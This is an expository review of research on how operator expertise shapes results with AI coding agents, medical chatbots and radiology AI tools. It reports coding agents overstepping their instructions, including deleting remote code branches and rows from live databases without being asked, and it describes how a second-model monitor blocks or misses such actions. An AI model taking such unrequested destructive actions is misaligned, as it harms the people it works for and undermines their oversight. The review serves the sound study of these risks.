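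That claim is stronger than the study's design supports. All 523 participants were recent recruits to one firm, working in their own area of focus. Their domain knowledge probably varied too little to predict much, and none of them was working far outside their field, as a software developer writing marketing copy would be. Some people may also have ended up in a different group by chance, since the quality of an agent's report on the same task can vary between attempts.

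KPMG, which advises clients on workforce training, describes the gap as coachable. Its *Behaviors Behind High-Impact AI Use* (2026) had similarly described the habits behind sophisticated use as teachable. The field study compared people as they were and did not test whether training could move anyone from the bottom group to the top one. It provides stronger evidence that a quarter of capable, AI-literate juniors can lower an agent's results by supervising it actively.

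### Approval fatigue and automatic checks

Supervising an agent includes deciding which of its actions deserve attention, and a product can take over some of that work. Coding agents that ask permission for everything make the decision harder because they cause approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that operators accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

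Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

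The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real operator, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss and supports Anthropic's earlier argument against requiring approval for every action. In ordinary use, operators also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections are probably matters of taste.

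Anthropic's auto mode is meant to be a compromise between constant approval prompts and no checks. Unlike plain auto-approve, it has a second model review actions that could do serious damage and block those that seem dangerous or beyond what the operator asked for. Routine steps, such as reading files, go ahead without review. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the operator, and repeated blocks bring back manual approval. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against agents that try too hard to help, such as one that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server.

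Before launch, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, but that sample is too small for a precise rate. In the August experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic had shown the testers. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so their review would have added very little. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, uses a similar check that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats using that check interrupt the operator at least once.

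Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step back for an operator who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes operators can stay attentive, which is more realistic for a few important decisions than for the hundredth prompt of the day. Many operators had already stopped relying on prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

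Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Beginners therefore start by giving the agent much of the freedom that experienced operators used to switch on themselves, but with a check that those operators lacked. The February difference between 20% and 40% comes from an earlier version of the product. A new study might find much less difference in how the two groups set up the agent, though they could still differ in when they interrupt it.

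Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the operator had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm. Operators also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

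Anthropic divided those sessions by permission mode, not by the operator's experience. The studies of practice and fluency counted approvals, interruptions and successful conversations, and the KPMG study scored reports. These studies show that experienced operators supervise differently and succeed somewhat more often, but none measures whether they prevent more harm than newcomers. In an experiment with deliberately hidden software defects, tool experience did not predict who caught them.

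## Who catches a coding agent's hidden mistakes

A coding agent can leave a defect in a program that still runs and passes its checks, so no visible failure prompts the operator to look again. Researchers can't tell from ordinary records whether skilled operators notice these defects more often, because defects that nobody noticed aren't recorded, but they can get around this by planting defects themselves.

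In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each person had six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code that visibly failed its checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could move on only once the code had passed automatic checks, and the researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality.

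Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39%. Their success rose with their own rating of their Python skill:

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups are very small. Beginners caught two of 12 defects, so one more catch would have raised their rate to 25%. Advanced programmers caught eight of 14. If skill made no difference, a link this strong between skill and success across all 36 people would arise by chance about four times in 100. More skilled programmers probably catch more silent defects, but the size of the gap is very uncertain, and even the advanced group left about four in ten defects in place.

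Experience with AI agents showed no such link. Participants who often delegated long tasks to agents resolved no more defects than those who rarely did. A study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result fits the IG experiment, where skill with AI tools didn't make up for missing knowledge of marketing. Long-time users approve and interrupt an agent's work differently from beginners, but nothing in this study suggests that those habits help with errors in work that appears successful.

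### Finding the missing refund

One of the six tasks shows what an operator has to know to catch a silent defect. The agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them instead of subtracting them from the total. For a member who paid a $40 charge and later got a full refund, the code gave a total of $40 instead of zero.

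An operator can expose the error by testing a charge together with an equal refund. To think of that test, they have to realise that refunds are a separate case and know that the answer should be zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task doesn't reveal the error. Testing a cancelled charge doesn't either, because ignoring a cancellation is correct.

Domain expertise helps with checking because a useful test needs a case that might go wrong and a correct answer to compare with the program's output, and both come from knowledge of the subject. An accountant could supply them without reading any Python. A programmer can also read the code and notice that it skips refunds, but that too depends on knowing how refunds should be handled.

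Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, perhaps because almost everyone understands refunds. Nine of the 12 people who faced its silent defect caught it. The hardest task was to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and one starting at ten, and only one person in 12 noticed. Someone who schedules rooms for a living might have thought of that case immediately, but Dissanayake and colleagues measured only programming skill, not knowledge of billing or timetables. The catch rate varied more between tasks (8% to 75%) than between beginners and advanced programmers, so the type of defect may matter at least as much as the operator's programming skill.

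The result seems to conflict with the Claude Code data, in which people in software occupations had only a small advantage over everyone else. But a session in that data could have counted as a verified success even if the program still had the refund bug. Programming skill may add little to an operator's chance of getting a program that appears to work, but still help them find hidden bugs in it.

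### Most people checked, but not for the right thing

Few participants simply accepted the agent's code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. The researchers traced what participants did in each case, and their counts show where the 43 unresolved defects got through:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
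| Checked only in general terms, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of these cases, the participant never tested for a risk specific to the task. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. The agent then gives a reassuring answer, but the operator still doesn't know which cases it tried.

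In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), participants also rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. A rule that operators call in an expert when unsure would therefore have missed most of these errors.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people used the scale differently. An employer might learn more by asking operators what they tested than whether they are sure.

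### What one round of feedback taught

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. The clearest change was that they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. The share who went beyond the compulsory checks stayed at about 92%.

This suggests people can learn part of the skill quickly. The improvement, about 24 percentage points, is more than half the difference between beginners and advanced programmers. If the improvement held up outside the laboratory, a short exercise with planted defects might be a practical way to train operators, including those who already know the subject well.

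However, the feedback also revealed that the tasks contained traps. One participant said they checked more thoroughly in the second round because they had failed a task they felt sure of. Part of the improvement may therefore come from suspicion, which could fade after a few weeks of good work from the agent. The results by task order hint at this. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

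Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice with the tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues don't break the improvement down by skill, so it's unclear whether the beginners caught up or everyone improved equally.

The experiment may overstate or understate how well operators catch hidden mistakes. The agent planted a silent defect in a third of the tasks, probably far more often than a current agent would make such a mistake on code this simple. Rarer errors are harder to stay alert for, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants, so operators may miss more of them in real work. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

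### Good code that its owner doesn't understand

An operator needs some understanding of how a program works to choose a good test or tell whether a fix is right. Letting an agent write the program may weaken that understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half, chosen at random, got an agent that edited their code directly. The other half got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind current ones.

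Each student first took a 12-question quiz to measure their background skill in web programming. Students with higher quiz scores built better games if they used the chatbot, but the scores did not predict game quality among the agent users, because almost all of their games were good. A teacher or employer who saw only the agent users' games could not have told the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

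The difference reappeared when the students answered questions about their own code without looking at it. Background skill predicted scores among both agent users and chatbot users, and agent users did worse overall. When students had to pick which of two equivalent snippets was in their program, agent users were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, and chatbot users were right 96% of the time. But the two groups did about equally well (74% and 75%) at predicting how the game would behave if part of the code changed. That ability is probably more useful for catching mistakes than recognising one's own code.

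All the students then had to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game, with only the limited chatbot to help. Background skill predicted how well students who had first used the chatbot did, but had no clear effect among those who had used the agent. Balepur and colleagues suggest that experts and novices may struggle about equally once the agent is gone.

That conclusion is tentative, because 27 agent users are too few to rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers analysed both groups together, students with more background skill did better on the follow-up task, apparently because they understood their code better. The former agent users did about as well as the others. They started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

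The gap between expert and novice operators seems to have closed in the first submissions. A stronger model would probably keep it closed, since GPT-4.1 was already enough for this task, but it wouldn't necessarily help a student understand the result. The study included no planted defects, so it can't show that the students who understood their code would have caught more errors.

The students had a fair idea of how well they understood their code, as their ratings rose and fell with their test scores. In the defect experiment, confidence that the code was correct was a poor guide to whether it was. Operators may be better at judging whether they understand a program than whether it works. If so, whether they understand it would be the better question to ask before they approve it.

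### How professionals keep control

Professional developers reviewed other people's code long before agents existed. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

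The developers exercised much of their control before the agent wrote any code. Of the 13 observed, 11 planned the design themselves or revised a plan the agent had drafted. They then gave the agent the work in small pieces, which keeps each change short enough to read. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median developer had it carry out about two steps per instruction.

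Nine developers working in areas they knew carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working outside their area let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, for instance by trying out the interface. They were experienced engineers, but in an unfamiliar area they relied on checks that can easily miss a silent defect.

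In the survey, 65 of the 99 developers mentioned their own expertise as critical to using agents well. They were especially wary of delegating business logic, the rules of the organisation the software serves, such as how a refund affects a balance. Fifteen described agents as unsuitable for business logic or other work that needs domain knowledge, and only two described them as suitable.

Huang and colleagues recorded what developers did and said, but not how many defects the developers' methods caught. People may also be more careful when a researcher is watching them for 45 minutes. The models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are now old, and developers may now give larger tasks to stronger models.

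Interviews from the same summer are less reassuring. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Some read every line of the agent's code. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They rarely watched an agent while it worked.

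Several developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to being no judge of Go. Reading every line protects an operator only if they would recognise a bad one, so a company that requires human review also needs to check whether the reviewer knows that language and that part of the system.

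### Security flaws in code that the agent wrote alone

A security flaw is often a silent defect, because the program works normally until somebody exploits the flaw. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in real projects. Their collection of coding agent sessions was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had agreed to log their sessions, and the records show which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote.

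In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed to the project. The researchers call this vibe coding, regardless of how carefully anyone reviewed the code. In another 34%, the developer and the agent both wrote some of the code. In the remaining 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other help, such as explaining existing code.

Baumann and colleagues then ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. In the September data, vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 3.2 times the rate for collaborative commits (0.15) and 3.8 times the rate for commits that people wrote alone (0.12).

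These figures compare ways of working, not experts with novices. The same developer might let an agent build a prototype and then write a payment system by hand. Many of the vibe coders also seemed skilled. When a model sorted users by their behaviour, the most common type, even in vibe-coding sessions, was the "expert nitpicker", who makes precise technical corrections. Developers corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts, whichever way they were working.

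The low rate for collaborative commits may mean that developers fix insecure code when they work on it alongside the agent. But the rates are not adjusted for the kind of code, and developers may also write the sensitive parts themselves and leave simpler projects to the agent. One Semgrep rule produced a third of all findings. It flags automated workflows that refer to an outside component by a label that the component's owner could later attach to different code. If vibe coders set up more of these workflows, their rate would be higher even if the rest of their code were equally safe. Also, not every Semgrep finding is a flaw that an attacker could use.

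An operator doesn't need to be a security expert to run a scanner, and a company could require a scan of every commit. That would reduce skilled operators' advantage in catching flaws that match a known pattern. A scan wouldn't catch the missing refund, because code that ignores refunds isn't insecure and no general rule specifies what the total should be.

### Can another agent do the checking?

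A second agent could look for errors that don't match a known pattern. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents found in software projects with those that the projects' maintainers fixed. The agents were more likely to find logical errors that make a program's behaviour subtly wrong. People were more likely to find departures from a program's intended behaviour, or failures visible to anyone running it. Bugs that occur only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of the human findings but 0.7% of the agents'.

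Most of the agents' findings didn't match any bug the maintainers had fixed, but a panel of agents judged most of the unmatched findings to be real bugs too. The maintainers had evidently missed many bugs or hadn't thought them worth fixing. People and agents tend to find different bugs, so using both should catch more than using either alone.

The refund error has features of both kinds. It is a subtle logical error that a single well-chosen input exposes, which suits an agent, but it also departs from the written requirements. A current model given those requirements would have a good chance of finding it. It would be much less likely to do so if the rule were unwritten, for example if everyone in the billing department knew that the company refunds a fee only within 30 days but nobody had written this down. Somebody who knows the rule would first have to tell the agent.

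## Patients and the public using medical chatbots

Patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have a harder job than a billing clerk who knows an unwritten refund rule, because patients often don't know which details a doctor would want. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

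Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots as medical assistants with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice.

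When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users, at more than 40% according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

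The 60-point gap in naming conditions may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists many possibilities has more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was about 12 points for choosing the level of care, which had only one right answer and matters more for safety because it determines how soon a patient gets treatment. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, so even an operator who passed on every detail and accepted every answer would often have been wrong.

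No group of doctors used the same chatbots, so the experiment can't measure the operator gap.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
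| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, some 26 points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in conversation, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion.

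This second loss comes partly from the chatbots' suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants did hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. A doctor could often have ruled out some of the wrong suggestions.

To see how the first loss happened, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of the 16 mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to gallstones. The model suggested indigestion or reflux, according to AAP's *Not a real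 doctor*. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. But lay users could sometimes correct the model, as when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic (pain usually caused by a kidney stone) and the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

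The most dangerous example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Two participants asked GPT-4o about this case, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care. The other did not mention the sudden onset, and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised lying down in a dark, quiet room.

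A sudden onset is one of the main clues that separate a bleed from a migraine. The second participant's scenario included this clue, but the participant had no particular reason to think it important. GPT-4o still should have done better with what it was told, because meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this case, can cause the same three symptoms and is also an emergency. The model could have asked how the headache began. Two conversations can't prove that the word "suddenly" made the difference, because a model's answers vary even when the message is the same.

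The participants earned £2.25 each and were not ill. Real patients have more reason to take care and can answer questions about symptoms the scenarios left out. But they also have to notice their own symptoms, possibly while frightened or in pain, whereas the participants had them written out in plain English.

### Old models and a missing trial

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are far behind current models. They expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether people using them would do better too. Merali's experiment with consultants and analysts gives some reason for doubt, because better models did not improve the quality of their work.

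No published trial from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with lay users and a newer model, so it is unknown whether the shortfall has shrunk. One of Bean's co-authors argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But much of the newer evidence comes from tests of models answering written cases alone. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. Newer models were no more accurate overall, and the best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Those models are now also old, and the test can't show what a patient would have left out.

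A Chinese trial may provide a better answer. Registered as *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople-large language model collaboration in China*, it was designed to compare lay people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with lay people using a search engine, with the model alone and doctors as further benchmarks. The registry lists the trial as finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, but its results do not seem to have been published. Even when published, they would apply to models from early 2025 or before.

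Developers can't easily replace human participants with simulated patients when testing medical chatbots. Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient in the same ten scenarios, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients mostly differed from those that were hard for people.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

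OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested its triage (its advice on how urgently a patient needs care). They used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

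In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care, when a relative had minimised the symptoms.

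OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson said the product is designed for conversations in which people ask follow-up questions and add context, not for single responses to a scenario (Advisory Board, 2026).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed version of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the model to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested this exam-style format on newly written cases and found that it could cause failures. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the runs with letters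 and all 25 with free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

An early version of the paper, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, concluded that the format, not the models' ability, drove such failures. The researchers have since narrowed that claim because a second experiment, using the original 60 cases and six models, pointed the other way:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
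|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text, the most natural format, now had the worst result, but its failures were milder than they appear from the figure. Two models acting as judges had to reduce each answer to one of four letters, and in every failure they scored the advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers actually told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their ketones were high.

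The emergency figures also come from very few cases. The original 52% is based on four of the 60 cases, and those four covered only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each was tested in 16 versions, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 were under-triaged, including 28 about asthma. A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately, so the dispute is partly about medicine rather than AI.

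Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested other models, and their results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

Patients did not use the chatbot themselves in either study. Both studies gave the model a complete, organised account of the case, whereas many of Bean's participants left out something important. Both also scored only the advice, but a patient might ignore it, or remember "see a doctor" and forget the warning about ketones. These problems would make real results worse than the test results. Follow-up questions could improve real results, and people with an obvious emergency may call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that tools like this need a controlled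 trial before release.

### Can the chatbot ask for what the patient leaves out?

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A chatbot that did this well could supply some of the expertise its user lacks. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of an ambiguous complaint that would need emergency care if the user also reported weakness on one side of the body. If the user had only skipped a meal and soon felt better, brief self-care advice might be enough. The chatbot could distinguish these cases with one question, but if it gives an answer covering both, the user has to decide which applies.

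In the ChatGPT Health replication, about 37% of the models' free-text answers included a direct question to the patient, and 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. But the test ended after one message, so nobody could reply.

The best evidence that questions help comes from an older technology, the symptom checker, an app that takes the user through a structured series of questions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, found that lay people chose the right level of care 53.2% of the time before using a good symptom checker and 64.5% afterward. Those who used a large language model instead showed almost no change, with 54.8% before and 54.2% after. The two tools differ in more than their questions, so the trial can't prove that the questions caused the improvement. It does show that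 lay people's decisions can improve without medical training.

Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It selects a flowchart, asks the patient each question in ordinary language, and uses the reply to choose a branch. In simulated conversations it chose the right branch 99.1% of the time, but Bean and colleagues found that such simulations are a poor guide to how people behave.

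In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), Google tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to ask users for more context about their problem. It showed its best answer so far in a side panel while it continued to ask questions. In the main experiment, 130 people without medical jobs discussed a health question of their own with both the adapted and the ordinary version, in random order. They rated the adapted version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants valued being asked questions even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

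That suggests people would put up with being questioned. But the experiment measured satisfaction and did not check whether participants reached the right conclusion. A larger Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and about as safe as the plain chatbot's. Users also felt better prepared. But all of them were already planning to see a doctor, so the study did not test whether an agent can help someone decide if they need one.

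Good questions would mainly address the first of the two losses in Bean's experiment, the details that never reached the model. Patients would still have to recognise which advice to follow. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge medical advice from chatbots, found that they can often do this, but not reliably. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that accurate advice was accurate, depending on the case. When the advice about chest pain, a possible sign of a heart attack, was wrong, only 42% disagreed that it was accurate, while 27% thought it was accurate and 31% were neutral.

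## Junior doctors and specialists using the same AI advice

The patients in Bean's experiment lost accuracy by leaving out details and then by failing to recognise the right suggestion. When a doctor uses AI to read a scan, the first problem mostly disappears, because the software gets the image directly. The doctor still has to judge the AI's answer, and a trainee may be much worse at this than a specialist. Several studies have given juniors and specialists the same advice, so they can measure the operator gap that Bean and colleagues could not. Most compare how often each group reaches the right answer. A few also test what happens when the AI is wrong, which matters more for safety.

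### Trainees gained more but stayed behind

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital to read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Nine were junior residents (trainees in their third or fourth year), four were senior residents in their final year, and four were consultants, who had finished their training. Each radiologist read every case first alone and then, after a month's break, with FxMammo, an AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores their risk. The readings took place in 2023, so the tool is now old.

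| Group | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI | Gap to consultants without AI | Gap to consultants with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 11.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 13.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | – | – |

The gap with the consultants halved for the senior residents but barely narrowed for the juniors. Even with AI, both groups found fewer cancers than the consultants had found without it. The consultants' gain of 2 points may be due to chance. The extra detections did not bring more false alarms, as all three groups correctly cleared 96–97% of the women without cancer when they used the tool.

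Seniority was only a rough guide to skill, since the senior residents had found slightly fewer cancers than the juniors before they got the tool. The group had only four people, so one or two could account for much of its larger gain. Every radiologist used the AI in the second round, after already seeing the cases once, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though it should have helped all three groups.

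Language models can also reduce differences between doctors' treatment decisions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 physicians in China, who decided how to treat suspected strokes, for instance with a clot-dissolving drug or by removing the clot mechanically. For randomly chosen patients, they also saw a recommendation and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that is far behind current ones.

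Junior stroke specialists made the correct decision 66.7% of the time without AI and 83.3% with it. The rate rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among junior nonspecialists and from 66.7% to 85.0% among senior nonspecialists. With AI, the three groups were within two points of each other and close to the 83% that the system scored alone on the study's pooled cases. One would expect this if the doctors mostly followed its advice.

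The two experts in the study did not improve significantly. Yan and colleagues suggest that they had little room to improve, but two people are too few to show whether the others caught up with them. The number of decisions behind the percentages is also unclear. Yan and colleagues report that a single physician judged each case, and they list 161 cases from the months of the experiment, but their margins of error are narrow enough to imply roughly 2,000 decisions.

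### How general the pattern is

Reviews that combine many studies also find that AI narrows the gap. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments published between 2014 and early 2024. Doctors with less than five years' experience found 62% of cancers without AI and 77% with it. Those with ten years or more found 77% without it and 85% with it, so the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 8. Unlike the Singapore residents, the least experienced doctors with AI matched the most experienced without it.

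These averages are uncertain because half of the studies in the review had five readers or fewer, and many had only one reader at a given level of experience. For the least experienced doctors without AI, the margin of error around the average ran from 44% to 77%. The studies also labelled experience differently. One called radiologists with up to 13 years' experience junior, while another put anyone with more than three years in its top group. Zhao and colleagues sorted readers by years of experience instead of these labels, but still had to combine different cancers, scans and AI tools.

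*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection on CT scans, reports a gain of 17 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. According to the review, these figures should not be compared, because the studies defined "junior" differently and the senior figure came from a single study.

How much AI helps doctors detect broken bones depends heavily on the part of the body. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) found that AI usually helped trainees and emergency doctors most, narrowing their gap with experts without eliminating it. The gains were most consistent for hips and limbs. On X-rays of the neck and spine, however, the AI tools were often less sensitive than fully qualified radiologists. A trainee who trusts the tool equally for every body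 part might therefore get worse at detecting neck fractures while improving on hips. The review did not pool results across studies, so it gives no overall figure for how much of the gap remained.

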